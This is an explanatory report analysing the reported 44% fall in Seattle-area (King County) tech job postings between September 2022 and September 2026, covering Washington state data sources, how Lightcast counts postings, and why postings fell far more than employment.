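# The 44% fall in Seattle-area tech job postings, 2022 to 2026

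## The Axios report and Seattle's tech economy

Online job postings for computer and mathematical occupations in King County, Washington, fell 44% between September 2022 and September 2026. King County includes Seattle and the suburbs of Bellevue and Redmond, and Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters there. The occupations include software developers, data scientists and computer support technicians. Axios, a US news site with local editions, published the figure on 17 November 2026 in *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges* (Clarridge, 2026). The data come from the Employment Security Department (ESD), the Washington state agency that pays unemployment benefits and publishes the state's labour statistics.

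The fall took four years. Clarridge's headline gives the percentage, but the dates appear only in the body of the article, so someone who reads only the headline could think postings plunged in 2026. Fu reported in *Seattle job market is past its 'golden age' for tech workers*, a 2025 Seattle Times article, that postings for the same occupations in the same county had already dropped by half since the summer of 2022. Fu counted from a slightly different starting point, so one figure shouldn't be subtracted from the other, but together they suggest that most of the loss came before 2026.

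### The state data behind the figure

Clarridge relied on two publications from the Washington Employment Security Department (ESD), but the 44% comes only from the *Supply/demand report*. This monthly spreadsheet lists the number of new online job postings in each occupation and the number of people in the state's unemployment insurance system who claim under that occupation. ESD gets the postings from Help Wanted OnLine, a company that supplies data on job advertisements. Claimants in computer and mathematical occupations rose from 900 to 3,747 over the same four years, which is the "competition" in Clarridge's headline.

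ESD's contract with that company allows it to publish figures for a single county only if that county is its own workforce area. Washington has 12 workforce areas, and King is the only county in the Seattle-King area, according to Washington Employment Security Department's *King County profile* (2026). So "the Seattle area" in the headline means King County alone. Federal statistics usually also include Pierce County, around Tacoma, and Snohomish County, around Everett.

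The main page of the spreadsheet shows only the latest month, though ESD also posts the underlying data tables. Calculating a four-year change therefore requires comparing two months. Clarridge attributes the result to ESD's report but doesn't say who made the comparison. The article gives both counts for claimants, so readers can check that rise, but for postings it gives only the percentage fall.

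The other publication is ESD's labour market report for the third quarter of 2026, which the agency released the week before the article appeared. ESD writes these reports every quarter, mainly about the state as a whole. Anneliese Vance-Sherman (2025), the agency's chief labour economist, wrote the edition for the third quarter of 2025, *Washington labor market update*. It covers the unemployment rate, weekly benefit claims, the number of jobs in each industry and the long decline in the share of adults who work or look for work, but it doesn't count postings by occupation. Clarridge used the 2026 edition for an employment figure, a 12.4% fall in the number of jobs in King County's information sector since December 2022.

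The article's 44% figure tracks job postings in an occupation, the kind of work a person does, while its 12.4% figure tracks employment in an industry, the kind of business the employer runs. A software developer at a hospital has a computer occupation but works in the health care industry, and an accountant at a software publisher works in the information sector without having a computer occupation. Economists and reporters often use the information sector as a stand-in for tech, although it also includes telecoms, film and news.

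### A region built around two employers

Microsoft moved to the Seattle suburbs from New Mexico in 1979, and Jeff Bezos founded Amazon there in 1994. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *One-third of Seattle's downtown is empty* that the two companies drew engineers, executives and capital to a mid-sized city. At the peak of the boom, the region was adding roughly 40,000 jobs a year, according to the Puget Sound Regional Council, a planning body. Jon Scholes, who heads the Downtown Seattle Association, called Amazon's expansion a "once in a generation moment" in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech recession or transition?* and did not expect another company to arrive and grow at that rate.

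Other technology companies opened offices in the same labour market. Clarridge (2026), in *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up*, found at least 20 publicly announced rounds of job cuts affecting Seattle-area workers by late September 2026. The employers include Google, Meta, Oracle, Salesforce, Uber and TikTok, all with headquarters elsewhere, and local companies such as Zillow and Expedia. Amazon is much larger than most of them. A single Amazon round at the start of the year cut nearly 2,200 jobs in Washington, more than twice the 1,044 cut in the nine rounds that Clarridge itemises from early August to mid-September.

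The number of tech workers in the region depends on the definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Seattle-Tacoma-Bellevue* (2026) uses the same occupational group as the 44% figure, but for the three-county area. In May 2025, computer and mathematical occupations made up 9.3% of jobs there, or roughly 195,000 people, compared with 3.4% of jobs nationally. The commercial property firm CBRE (2026) put the number at 213,010 for 2025, using a broader list of more than 20 occupations that includes hardware engineers and computer systems managers.

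CBRE's count comes from its yearly ranking of North American cities for "tech talent", which was published on 12 August 2026 and put Seattle second of 50 markets, behind the San Francisco Bay Area. People who doubt that the region is in trouble can cite this ranking. CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent* (2026) combines 13 weighted measures and gives the most weight to concentration, the share of a market's workers who have tech jobs. That share is 10.2% in the Seattle metropolitan area, according to the local technology news site GeekWire, against an average of 5.5% across the 50 markets, but Seattle ranks seventh by number of tech workers.

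The score is meant to help employers decide where to hire as well as workers decide where to look. A large supply of experienced engineers benefits employers whether or not those engineers have jobs, so an area can rank high even when tech workers there struggle to find work. GeekWire also pointed out that the workforce figures stop at 2025, so they exclude the layoffs of 2026.

CBRE found that Seattle's tech workforce grew by 24,590 people, or 13.1%, between 2022 and 2025, even as postings fell steeply. The Bay Area lost 23,900 over the same period. Postings measure advertised demand for new workers, not the number of people employed, so both Seattle figures can be right. The 44% fall in postings does not mean that Seattle lost 44% of its tech jobs, or anything close to it. CBRE also found that 62.9% of the area's software engineers work in the tech industry. The rest, more than a third,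 work for other kinds of employer, and their jobs count towards the workforce total whatever happens at software companies.

### What the work pays

Seattle differs most from an ordinary American city in pay, although published averages vary widely because each covers a different group of people.

| Source | Who is in the average | Area and year | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Employment Security Department | Everyone employed in the information sector | King County, 2025 | $368,655 |
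| CBRE | Tech workers at tech companies | Seattle area, 2024 | $190,050 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Computer and mathematical occupations in any industry | Three counties, May 2025 | $72.96 an hour, or about $152,000 a year |
| Washington Employment Security Department | All workers in the state's payroll records | King County, 2025 | $136,801 |

Part of the gap between the first row and the third probably comes from bonuses and stock awards, which make up much of the pay at the largest tech companies and which the federal hourly survey mostly excludes. Executives' pay also raises the information-sector average. For someone in a computer occupation with an ordinary salary, the federal figure is probably the closest estimate. It is still about a quarter above the national average of $57.73 an hour for the same occupations.

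The information sector's average pay is more useful for judging how much the county depends on the industry. In 2025 the sector had 124,584 of King County's 1,436,709 jobs in ESD's payroll records, a little under 9%. Those jobs multiplied by their average pay come to about 23% of all the wages that employers in the county paid. The monthly estimate for September 2026 was 125,500 information jobs, 1,600 fewer than a year earlier, while total employment in the county rose by 1,800.

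### Why finding another job used to be easy

For most of three decades, people who lost tech jobs in Seattle were looking for work in a growing industry. In The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle*, Vance-Sherman dated the very high growth to the 1990s. Growth was still strong around 2020. Built In's *Seattle Ranked Second for Tech Talent in North America* gives a figure of 184,660 tech workers from an earlier edition of the CBRE ranking, 35.4% more than five years before.

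Local colleges produced too few graduates to fill all the new positions. They had a little over 23,000 graduates in technology, mathematics and statistics from 2018 through 2022, according to CBRE's *Brief #2* (2023), and only four other markets in the United States and Canada had a larger surplus of new tech jobs over tech graduates. Employers had to recruit from other places or from each other, so an experienced engineer who was already in Seattle and suddenly available was useful to them.

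The pandemic tightened an already tight market. Fu reported that information-sector employment in Seattle and Bellevue rose 13.9% from the start of 2020 to the middle of 2022, while total private employment rose 0.3%. Across the state, too, fewer people were competing for more openings. Vance-Sherman describes record numbers of postings, more people quitting and fewer layoffs, and new unemployment claims dropped below 5,000 a week in 2022.

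A software engineer who gave only the first name James told Fu that looking for a job used to mean making a LinkedIn profile public. Half a dozen messages from recruiters would then arrive each day, two or three of them interesting. Not everyone found work that fast, even in good years. Laura Close, a career coach for tech workers, told Fu that a decade earlier her clients could land a job in five months. That is within the roughly six months that unemployment benefits typically last.

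Information-sector employment in Seattle and Bellevue began to slip in the summer of 2022 and fell almost every month through the end of 2023. It held steady in 2024 and dipped again in 2025. By then, according to Fu, the gains of the early pandemic were gone. Lichtenberg reported that the wider region lost a net 13,000 jobs in 2025, its first annual decline since the pandemic. Axios (2026) noted in January that Seattle no longer had the highest share of workers employed in tech among large US cities.

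Vance-Sherman's description of the current market is less dramatic than the headlines and probably more helpful. Statewide, the information sector shrank in 2022 and 2023 and has stayed about level since, with new hiring roughly matching departures. "Flat is unusual for this traditionally high-growth sector," Vance-Sherman told Clarridge in September 2026. Seattle's tech workers had made career plans, and sometimes taken on mortgages, expecting that there would always be another opening.

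The 44% fall covers almost exactly the years in which that expectation failed, but Clarridge's short article leaves open what the number measures. Help Wanted OnLine counts job advertisements rather than jobs. The September 2022 starting point also matters, because US tech postings had peaked only a few months earlier, in mid-2022, according to CBRE. The cause of the fall is disputed. Fu reported that the tech industry attributes it to over-hiring during the pandemic. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon cut Washington jobs while trying to free up money for artificial intelligence. A count of job postings cannot show whether companies cut staff to pay for AI or replaced them with it.

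## What counts as a tech job posting

Every posting in ESD's table starts as an advertisement on a company's careers page or a job board. Help Wanted OnLine, which supplies the counts, is a data programme, though ESD describes it as a company. The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, runs it with Lightcast, the labour-market data firm that collects the advertisements. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains how the firm builds its postings data in general. Help Wanted OnLine draws on the same collection, though some details may differ.

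### From a careers page to ESD's table

Lightcast lists more than 220,000 job boards and company websites as current or past sources. It writes a program for each site that regularly copies the jobs posted there. The programs read only public pages, so the count excludes jobs that a company advertises only to its own staff.

The same job often appears on the employer's site, on Indeed and on several smaller boards, so Lightcast discards up to 80% of what it collects as duplicates. Its programs first skip any advertisement they have already copied from the same site. Lightcast then compares job title, company and location across sites, and counts matches within 60 days of the first advertisement as one posting. After that, a new advertisement for the job counts again. In Lightcast's example, a company that advertised one job every day for a year on different sites would add six postings to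 the data. Lightcast also removes about 1% of the data each month as junk, such as pyramid schemes and jobs that require workers to invest their own money.

Next, Lightcast assigns each posting an occupation. It applies written rules first and uses a machine learning model only when no rule matches. It then converts its own job categories into the official federal codes. According to Lightcast's *HWOL Changelog*, a list of changes to Help Wanted OnLine, the official codes were right a little over 80% of the time before an upgrade in April 2024. The system behind the upgrade is close to 90% accurate. Many of the mistakes are probably mix-ups between similar occupations, such as web developer and software developer, which don't change the total for the whole group.

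Lightcast also records a city for each posting and matches it to a county. Most advertisements name a major city rather than a neighbourhood, and if one names several cities, Lightcast keeps only the first. ESD then groups the postings by workforce area. Seattle's area covers only King County, so the 44% figure includes postings for jobs in Redmond but not in Everett or Tacoma, even if the same people would apply for both.

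The months may not be calendar months. Lightcast's *When is HWOL data updated?* gives a 2026 release schedule in which each month of Help Wanted OnLine data runs from the 14th to the 13th. If ESD's table follows that schedule, "September 2026" means mid-August to mid-September. This makes little difference to a four-year change as long as both Septembers cover the same days.

### New postings and open postings

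Lightcast's monthly "newly posted" count covers postings that first appeared that month, and its "active" count covers all postings live at any time that month. ESD calls these new and total postings. A posting that first appears in August and is still live in September counts as new only in August but is part of the total in both months.

Total job postings far outnumber new ones. The November 2022 edition of *Real-Time Employer Demand*, a monthly bulletin from Washington's Employment Security Department, gives 170,475 total postings and 68,699 new ones in the state for September 2022. Subtracting the bulletin's figures for the state without King County leaves 87,579 total postings and 34,664 new ones in the county.

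Total and new postings can also change at different rates. Carlisle (2018), in *Real-Time Employer Demand*, cited ESD figures showing that total postings outside King County fell 5.0% in the year to November 2017, while new postings fell 20.0%. In Oregon, which uses the same data, Coury and Hendrickson (2026) reported in *Job Opening Trends in Help Wanted Online Ads* that total advertisements rose by 10,000 between August and September 2026, to 97,700, but new ones rose by only 1,800.

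Clarridge doesn't say which count of job postings fell 44% in King County, but it was probably new postings. The Washington Employment Security Department (ESD) introduces its report as a comparison of "open jobs" with people claiming benefits, but it describes the main tables as comparing new postings with claimants in each broad occupational group. Clarridge's article also compares postings with claimants for a broad occupational group. The figure could instead come from the report's "gap analysis" tab, which ESD added in 2017 and which used total postings, or from the underlying data tables.

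ESD's bulletin allows a rough estimate of how many postings the percentage represents. Total postings in computer and mathematical occupations across Washington fell by 2,544, or 13.5%, between September and October 2022, so there were about 18,800 in September. King County had 51% of the state's postings in all occupations and almost certainly at least that share of its computer postings, which puts the county's total for computer postings between 9,700 and 18,800. About 40% of all postings in the county were new, and the estimates below assume the same share for computer postings.

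| Count | King County, all occupations, September 2022 | Computer and mathematical, September 2022 (estimate) | After a 44% fall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New postings | 34,664 | 3,800 to 7,500 | 2,100 to 4,200 |
| Total postings | 87,579 | 9,700 to 18,800 | 5,400 to 10,500 |

The real numbers are probably in the upper half of each range, because the state's large software employers are concentrated in King County. Lightcast has also revised its data since 2022, so ESD's current table may show a different figure for the same month.

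Job postings fluctuate from month to month. Washington State Wire's *Insight from new labor supply stats* (2021) reported that total computer postings in the state rose 9.6% between September and October 2021. They fell 5.7% the next month, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Real-Time Employer Demand* (2021). A 44% fall is far larger than these swings, but the percentage would probably have been different if the comparison had used August or October.

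### Which jobs are in the group

"Computer and mathematical" is major group 15 in the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal government's list of occupations. It contains about 20 detailed occupations, most of them in computing, including software developers, programmers, testers, web developers, systems analysts, security analysts, network and database specialists, and support technicians. The mathematical ones include data scientists, statisticians, actuaries and operations research analysts.

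Several jobs that most people in Seattle would call tech jobs are in other groups:

| Job advertised | Official group | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Database administrator at a Seattle hospital | Computer and mathematical | Yes |
| Software engineering manager | Management | No |
| Computer hardware engineer | Architecture and engineering | No |
| Product manager at a software company | Usually management, with marketing managers | Usually not |
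| IT project manager | Computer and mathematical, under "all other" computer occupations | Yes |
| Remote developer, "Austin, Seattle or Denver" | Computer and mathematical | No, because Austin comes first |
| Remote developer, with separate advertisements for Seattle and Austin | Computer and mathematical | Yes, once in each city |

Managers are the largest omission from the 44% figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists management separately from computer and mathematical occupations, with average pay of $88.53 an hour in the Seattle area. ESD's bulletin also separates the two, and its figures imply about 23,900 total management postings across the state in September 2022, more than in computer and mathematical occupations, though only some were at tech companies. If a company removes a layer of engineering managers and stops advertising for them, the 44% figure doesn't capture that decline.

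Product managers are hard to classify because the title covers different work at different companies, and the occupation code depends on how Lightcast's rules classify the advertisement. A "technical program manager" could be counted as tech or non-tech. These classifications affect the size of the count more than its change over four years, unless employers started using different titles for the same work.

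Remote jobs are a bigger problem for a local figure. Lightcast's check for duplicates includes location, so one remote opening advertised separately in ten cities can count as ten postings. A single advertisement that lists ten cities counts as one posting, in the first city listed. In January 2026, Lightcast (2026) added national postings, which belong to no state and so can't appear in a county's count. King County's figure could therefore change because employers advertise remote work differently, even if they want to hire the same number of people there.

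### When a posting is not a vacancy

Lightcast warns that postings and vacancies are not the same, and calls postings "a measure of recruitment marketing". The federal survey of job openings, by contrast, asks employers how many positions they are trying to fill. The relationship can be written as:

postings = vacancies × postings per vacancy

If the number of postings per vacancy was the same in 2022 and 2026, a 44% fall in postings means a 44% fall in vacancies, even if that number was far from one. The two percentages differ only if the number changed, and it could have risen or fallen depending on the cause.

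An employer can hire 50 developers through one advertisement. Lightcast collects the number of openings when it can, but the advertisement still counts as one posting. Such advertisements were probably more common in 2022, when large companies were hiring quickly. If so, the 2022 count missed a larger share of vacancies than the 2026 count, and vacancies fell by more than 44%.

A job that stays open for five months can count three times if the employer keeps reposting it, because the duplicate check covers only 60 days. Employers struggled to fill jobs in 2022, so more of that year's postings may have been repeats. That would make the fall in postings larger than the fall in vacancies.

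Some employers advertise without intending to hire, to collect résumés for later, and some leave an advertisement up after filling the job. Lightcast looks for messages such as "this job is no longer active" and drops each advertisement after at most 60 days, which limits how long it counts jobs that have been filled. Outdated advertisements have less effect on the number of new postings, because each posting counts only in the month it appears. But Lightcast can't distinguish a new advertisement for a job that doesn't exist from a real one.

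The common complaint that some postings have no real job behind them does not by itself make the 44% fall an exaggeration. For every 100 postings in 2022, there were 56 in 2026. If 20% were fake in both years, real postings would have fallen from 80 to about 45, which is still a 44% fall. If the fake share had instead risen from 10% to 30%, real postings would have fallen from 90 to 39, or 56%. These shares are invented, but any rise in the fake share would make the real fall larger than 44%.

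Some vacancies are never advertised publicly because a manager hires a former colleague, takes a referral, or moves someone from another team. A company that is cutting jobs has more reason to fill its remaining openings from inside. Public postings would then fall faster than vacancies, though outside job seekers would notice little difference between a job that was never advertised and one that doesn't exist.

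These effects push in different directions, and their sizes can't be measured from advertisements alone. Washington's Employment Security Department (ESD) is cautious with the data in its own work. *How we determine demand for occupations* (2025) explains that ESD labels occupations "in demand" based mainly on employment projections. Counts of postings and claimants can change the label only when they significantly contradict the projections. ESD also generally requires the larger of the two counts to exceed 100, or to be between 50 and 100 and more than 10% of the occupation's projected annual openings. Local workforce boards then review the list. Small numbers are not the problem for the computer group in King County, which is well above those minimums.

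### Changes in how Lightcast counts

The number of postings per vacancy also changes when the data supplier finds more advertisements or sorts them differently. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Real-Time Employer Demand* (2020) documents one such change. In February 2020, Help Wanted OnLine switched its data supplier from Gartner to Burning Glass, which later became part of Lightcast. Burning Glass covered more job boards, including Indeed and Glassdoor, but dropped postings after 61 days, much sooner than Gartner had. It also treated a posting that reappeared just after closing as a duplicate.

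In early 2022, the supplier also became better at detecting expired advertisements, which lowered the total count but did not affect new advertisements, according to The Conference Board's *Online Labor Demand Falls Slightly in January* (2022). At about the same time, Washington's total postings fell 17.9%, from 214,316 in December 2021 to 176,006 in January 2022, as reported in the February edition of Washington Employment Security Department's *Real-Time Employer Demand* (2022). Some of that drop may have been seasonal or a real decline in postings. This change and the earlier one both happened before September 2022, so neither affects the 44%, but anyone comparing total postings from 2021 onward could mistake the effect of this one for a collapse in hiring.

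Lightcast made several more changes between the two Septembers. After a cyberattack in March 2023, the firm reprocessed its postings data and delivered it through a new system, according to its changelog. Michigan Labor Market Information's *Online Job Ad Snapshot February 2026* (2026) still warns readers about the change of source in April 2023. In June 2023, Lightcast corrected an error in its definition of active jobs and revised the figures back to 2015. In November 2023, it introduced a new method for removing duplicates, which changed past counts by 1% to 3% on average, and revised the monthly files back to January 2022. The April 2024 upgrade gave every past posting a new occupation code, and Lightcast told clients to expect shifts between occupations.

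Lightcast applied these changes to older data too, so they should mostly cancel out if ESD's table contains the revised figures. ESD did update its history after the 2020 switch. If the table still uses the September 2022 figure that ESD first published, the comparison is between postings sorted by the old software and postings sorted by the new software.

The changes since the middle of 2025 are more likely to distort the result:

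- **June and July 2025:** Lightcast's *Lighcast Postings (US)* reports that the firm added specialist and state job boards, brought back a site it had dropped, and got better at collecting from Indeed and from employers' own application systems. All of this raised the number of postings, which would make the four-year fall look smaller.
- **Late 2025:** A large job board changed its policy, and Help Wanted OnLine changed its method in response. *Annual Michigan Online Job Advertisements Climb in 2025* (2026), a state government release, says that this may have altered figures for the second half of 2025. It names neither the board nor the direction of the change.
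- **January 2026:** Lightcast improved the way it matches postings to cities and added the national postings described above. It expected about 5% more postings nationally each month, but only from January 2023 onwards. If the change reached ESD's data, September 2026 reflects the new method and September 2022 the old one.

The known changes in Lightcast's coverage are small compared with the fall in postings. If Lightcast found 5% more of the county's advertisements in 2026 than in 2022, the underlying fall would be about 47%. If it found 3% fewer, the fall would be about 42%. Lightcast would have had to lose nearly half of the county's tech advertisements to show a 44% fall when advertising hadn't changed. Losing a very large job board could in principle seriously distort the count, and the size of the late-2025 change is unknown. But many jobs on such a board also appear on the employer's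 own site, which Lightcast collects separately, and the same data showed Michigan's advertisements rising 13.6% in 2025. The job site Indeed also publishes an index of software postings from its own listings, which provides a check independent of Lightcast.

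## Why postings fell more than employment

Employment in King County's information sector fell 12.4% between December 2022 and September 2026, according to Clarridge, less than a third of the 44% fall in postings. Both figures can be right, because employment counts the jobs people hold at one moment, while postings track the jobs employers try to fill over a period. Employers advertise new positions and positions they want to refill after someone leaves. They don't advertise the jobs people stay in, which are nearly all jobs in any month.

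### A 44% fall with no job lost

Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation. In a good year employers create 6,000 new positions and replace 12,000 people who leave, so they advertise 18,000 jobs. A few years later they create no new positions and replace only 10,000 people. They advertise 10,000 jobs, 44% fewer than before, and 100,000 people still have work. The general rule is:

jobs advertised in a year = workforce × (growth rate + replacement rate)

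These numbers are invented, and the rule assumes one advertisement per job. Small changes in the two rates have a large effect:

| Workforce of 100,000 | Growth | Replacement | Jobs advertised | Compared with the boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 6% | 12% | 18,000 | |
| Growth stops, as many people leave | 0% | 12% | 12,000 | 33% fewer |
| Growth stops, fewer people leave | 0% | 10% | 10,000 | 44% fewer |
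| Employers leave 3,000 vacated jobs empty | −3% | 10% | 7,000 | 61% fewer |

Slower growth also tends to reduce replacement hiring. When Amazon creates a job and hires a developer from Zillow, Zillow has a job to fill and may hire from Expedia, so one new position can lead to several postings. When Amazon stops creating positions, people who would have left for a better offer stay where they are, and their employers don't need to replace them.

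Layoffs do not necessarily reduce job postings. A company that cuts 3,000 jobs but still replaces everyone who quits advertises as many jobs as before. If it also hires 3,000 people with different skills, it advertises more. A fall in postings is therefore poor evidence of how many people lost their jobs.

### How fast the sector was growing

The 6% in the example is close to the actual growth rate of Washington's information sector, which averaged 5.9% a year from 2016 to 2022, based on annual figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). The sector grew 9.1% in 2022, to 171,500 jobs. King County had 15,500 more information jobs in March 2022 than in March 2020, according to the Washington Employment Security Department. Employers there had to fill about 650 new positions a month, as well as replace people who left.

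The state's average then fell to 168,400 in 2023 and 163,700 in 2024, where it stayed in 2025. This is the flat sector that Vance-Sherman described to Clarridge. It corresponds to zero growth in the example, when employers advertise only to replace people. In Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Unemployment in Washington reaches highest rate since 2021* (2026), Vance-Sherman similarly cautioned against blaming tech for the state's rising unemployment, because the sector was also adding jobs in some areas.

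The largest companies have kept hiring through their layoffs. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were among the ten companies hiring the most workers on a list kept by the local workforce board, according to *Tech layoffs drive Seattle area unemployment above 5%*, a report from Seattle public radio station KUOW. Many of those hires probably filled vacated jobs or replaced one kind of worker with another, which would leave total employment about the same.

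The sector has stopped growing before. Washington's information jobs fell from 99,100 in 2001 to 92,400 in 2003, after the dot-com crash, and didn't pass the 2001 level until 2007. They barely changed between 2008, when there were 105,700, and 2013, when there were 106,100, then grew by 62% over the next nine years.

"Flat" may also slightly overstate employment in 2026. The state lost 3,200 information jobs, about 2% of the sector, in the year to June, including 2,900 at software publishers, according to Vance-Sherman (2026) in *The Monthly Employment Report*. A loss of this size needs some caution because the estimates vary so much from quarter to quarter. Vance-Sherman reported a fall of 2,800 in the third quarter of 2025 and a rise of 3,700 in the next.

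### Fewer people quitting

The other part of the flow is replacement, which depends on how often people leave. The federal Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) asks employers how many positions they have open, how many people they hired and how many left. Vance-Sherman gives these seasonally adjusted estimates for Washington:

| All industries | December 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
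| Job openings | 169,000 | 121,000 | −28.4% |
| Hires | 137,000 | 129,000 | −5.8% |
| All departures | 104,000 | 103,000 | −1.0% |
| Quits | 68,000 | 61,000 | −10.3% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 30,000 | 35,000 | +16.7% |

As in Seattle tech, job openings across Washington's economy fell much more than employment. Openings fell by more than a quarter over the same year, while total employment fell by only 0.2%.

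Total departures also hardly changed, but quits fell by 7,000 and layoffs rose by 5,000. Employers usually need to replace someone who quits, but usually don't replace someone they lay off, so fewer departures led to a job posting.

Openings fell much more than hires partly because the two are measured differently. JOLTS counts hires over a whole month but openings only on one day at the end of it. A job that takes two months to fill can appear in two monthly counts, and a job filled in a week may appear in none. Washington had 1.23 openings for every hire in December 2024 and 0.94 a year later, which suggests that employers were filling jobs faster. Faster hiring would also reduce total postings, because each advertisement would stay up for less time. It would not reduce new postings, which are probably what the 44% refers to.

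The survey is weak evidence about Seattle's tech workers because it covers restaurants and hospitals as well as software companies, and its state estimates are rough. In December 2025, it showed hires exceeding departures by 26,000, but the separate payroll survey showed a gain of only 9,000 jobs. The trend also depends on which months are compared. Openings and quits both rose slightly between July 2024 and July 2025, with openings going from 143,000 to 146,000, according to *2025 Labor market and economic report* (Vance-Sherman, Moll and colleagues, 2025).

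The change since 2022 is clearer than the change in any one year. Vance-Sherman and colleagues found that Washington had more job openings than unemployed people in every month from July 2021 to June 2023. September 2022 falls in the middle of that period. By mid-2025, hires, departures and openings were all back to about their pre-pandemic levels. Turnover in September 2022 was unusually high, so some of the later fall in postings was a return to normal. JOLTS can't show what happened after December 2025, because its monthly state figures ended then and the series is now annual.

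### Which industry Amazon and Microsoft belong to

The 12.4% figure also covers different jobs from the 44% figure, because the first tracks an industry and the second an occupation. Official industry codes apply to individual workplaces rather than whole companies, so one company's offices and warehouses can be in different industries.

Software publishers such as Microsoft belong to the information sector, so their accountants and salespeople count towards the 12.4% along with their developers. Firms that design computer systems for clients belong instead to professional and business services, as an ESD news release in The Suburban Times' *Payroll employment decreased in January* (2024) shows. That is why Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) could describe professional and business services as "the category that includes tech", although other Axios articles use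 the information sector. The county had 306,100 jobs in professional and business services in September 2026, 0.9% fewer than a year earlier, but the category also includes law firms, cleaners and temp agencies.

Amazon is harder to assign to one industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies online shops by what they sell, in the same retail categories as physical shops. Amazon's cloud computing business would fit in the information sector, and a head office can be classified separately as "management of companies", within professional and business services. ESD's county tables don't name employers, so they don't show which industries Amazon's office workers are counted in.

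Average pay gives some clues about which sector Amazon's engineers are counted in. Retail isn't among King County's five best-paid sectors, according to the Washington Employment Security Department, though its average pay would probably be very high if it included tens of thousands of Amazon engineers. The fifth-ranked sector pays an average of $136,163, and management of companies ranks second at $276,368.

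Layoff notices suggest that at least some of Amazon's staff are classified in the information sector. Clarridge reported that the local workforce board had counted 9,027 workers affected by notices in King and other counties by 18 August 2026, 6,766 of them in that sector. If none of Amazon's cuts at the start of the year were counted there, they would make up nearly all of the remaining 2,261, which is hard to believe. The board may classify companies differently from ESD, however. Amazon's office staff are probably split between information and head offices, with few in retail, but neither clue shows how many are in each.

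| Worker | In the 12.4% employment figure? | Would an advertisement for the job count in the 44%? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant at Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Developer at Amazon | Depends on the office | Yes |
| Developer at a computer consultancy | No | Yes |
| Television reporter | Yes | No |

If much of Amazon is outside the information sector, the 12.4% figure excludes many of the job cuts at one of the county's two dominant tech employers, as well as any hiring there. Fewer advertisements for developers at Amazon would reduce the postings count however the company is classified.

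### How much of the fall slower growth can explain

Employment in computer and mathematical occupations is a better match for the postings. It was roughly 195,000 across King, Pierce and Snohomish counties in May 2025. King County had an estimated 3,800 to 7,500 new postings for these occupations in September 2022. At that rate, employers would have posted 46,000 to 90,000 advertisements in a year, or 23% to 46% of the three-county workforce, compared with the 18% assumed in the example. The share for King County alone must have been higher, because its workforce is smaller.

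The real flow was therefore larger than in the example, and growth was a smaller part of it. A 44% fall would remove postings equal to 10% to 20% of the workforce each year. An end to 6% growth would account for 30% to 60% of that. The rest would have to come from fewer people changing jobs or from employers placing fewer advertisements for each job. In the example, the end of growth explains three quarters of the fall, which is probably too much.

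Growth in these occupations may not have ended. CBRE's broader count of tech workers rose 13.1% between 2022 and 2025, or about 4% a year. If growth in the example slowed only from 6% to 4%, replacement would have to halve, from 12% to 6%, to produce the same 44% fall. Lower turnover would then explain more of the fall than slower growth would. But much of CBRE's increase could have come early in the period.

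### Why King County seems to have lost more jobs than the state

The official employment figures are somewhat hard to reconcile. Clarridge reports that Washington's information sector had 160,700 jobs in September 2026, down 14,500 (8.3%) from 175,200 in December 2022. King County had 125,500 information jobs in September 2026. If that was 12.4% below December 2022, the county started with about 143,300 and lost about 17,800, more than the whole state lost.

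| Information sector | December 2022 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 175,200 | 160,700 | −14,500 |
| King County | 143,300 (implied) | 125,500 | −17,800 |
| Rest of the state (by subtraction) | 31,900 | 35,200 | +3,300 |

This is possible if the rest of Washington gained 3,300 information jobs, or about 10%. Recent figures make that doubtful. The state lost 3,200 information jobs in the year to June 2026, while Clarridge reported that King County lost only 800 in the year to July. The months don't match exactly, but the figures suggest the rest of the state was losing information jobs too. Any large gain outside the county would have had to come earlier.

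A mismatch between data series is a more likely explanation. For September 2025, the Washington Employment Security Department reports 127,100 information jobs in King County, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Economy at a Glance* reports 130,600. The difference of 3,500 is slightly larger than the gain that needs explaining.

Both agencies estimate employment from a survey of employers and later correct the estimates using tax records that nearly all employers must file, but they make the corrections at different times. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) says its next annual correction will replace the estimates for April 2025 to September 2026. ESD had already corrected its county figures through March 2026. In earlier quarterly reports, ESD cited the federal survey as the source of its statewide industry figures. If it did the same in the 2026 edition, Clarridge's county figure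 includes a correction that the state figure still lacks.

If the state's 160,700 is too high by the same 3,500, Washington would have lost 18,000 information jobs since December 2022, or 10.3%, and employment outside King County would have hardly changed. This estimate is rough because the gap between the two series in September 2025 may not have lasted a year. But it suggests that the state's 8.3% fall is too small, rather than that the county's 12.4% fall is too large.

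Seasonal hiring could also explain part of the mismatch. Washington's information sector normally adds about 2,600 jobs in June, according to Vance-Sherman, and some of those may be summer positions that end by autumn. ESD's county figures aren't seasonally adjusted. If the state figures are, comparing December with September would give different results for the county and the state, even if hiring had followed the same course in both.

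## How the September 2022 starting point shapes the figure

By September 2022 the national hiring boom had peaked, but the steepest part of the decline in Seattle postings had not begun. A comparison starting one month later would show a fall of about 35% instead of 44%.

### What two Septembers can show

Employers advertise more in some months than in others. In King County, new postings for all occupations fell 16% between October and December 2021, during the boom, according to bulletins from the Washington Employment Security Department. Comparing one September with another removes the seasonal part of such swings, but not the effects of one-off events, such as a large employer freezing hiring in one of the two months.

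The figure also compares only two months, so it doesn't show how postings changed between them. If September 2022 is set at 100, September 2026 is 56, an average fall of 13.5% a year. Postings could have dropped to 50 within a year and then slowly risen, or stayed near 90 until early 2026 and then fallen sharply. Clarridge's percentage would be the same in both cases, but someone looking for work in November 2026 would face a very different market.

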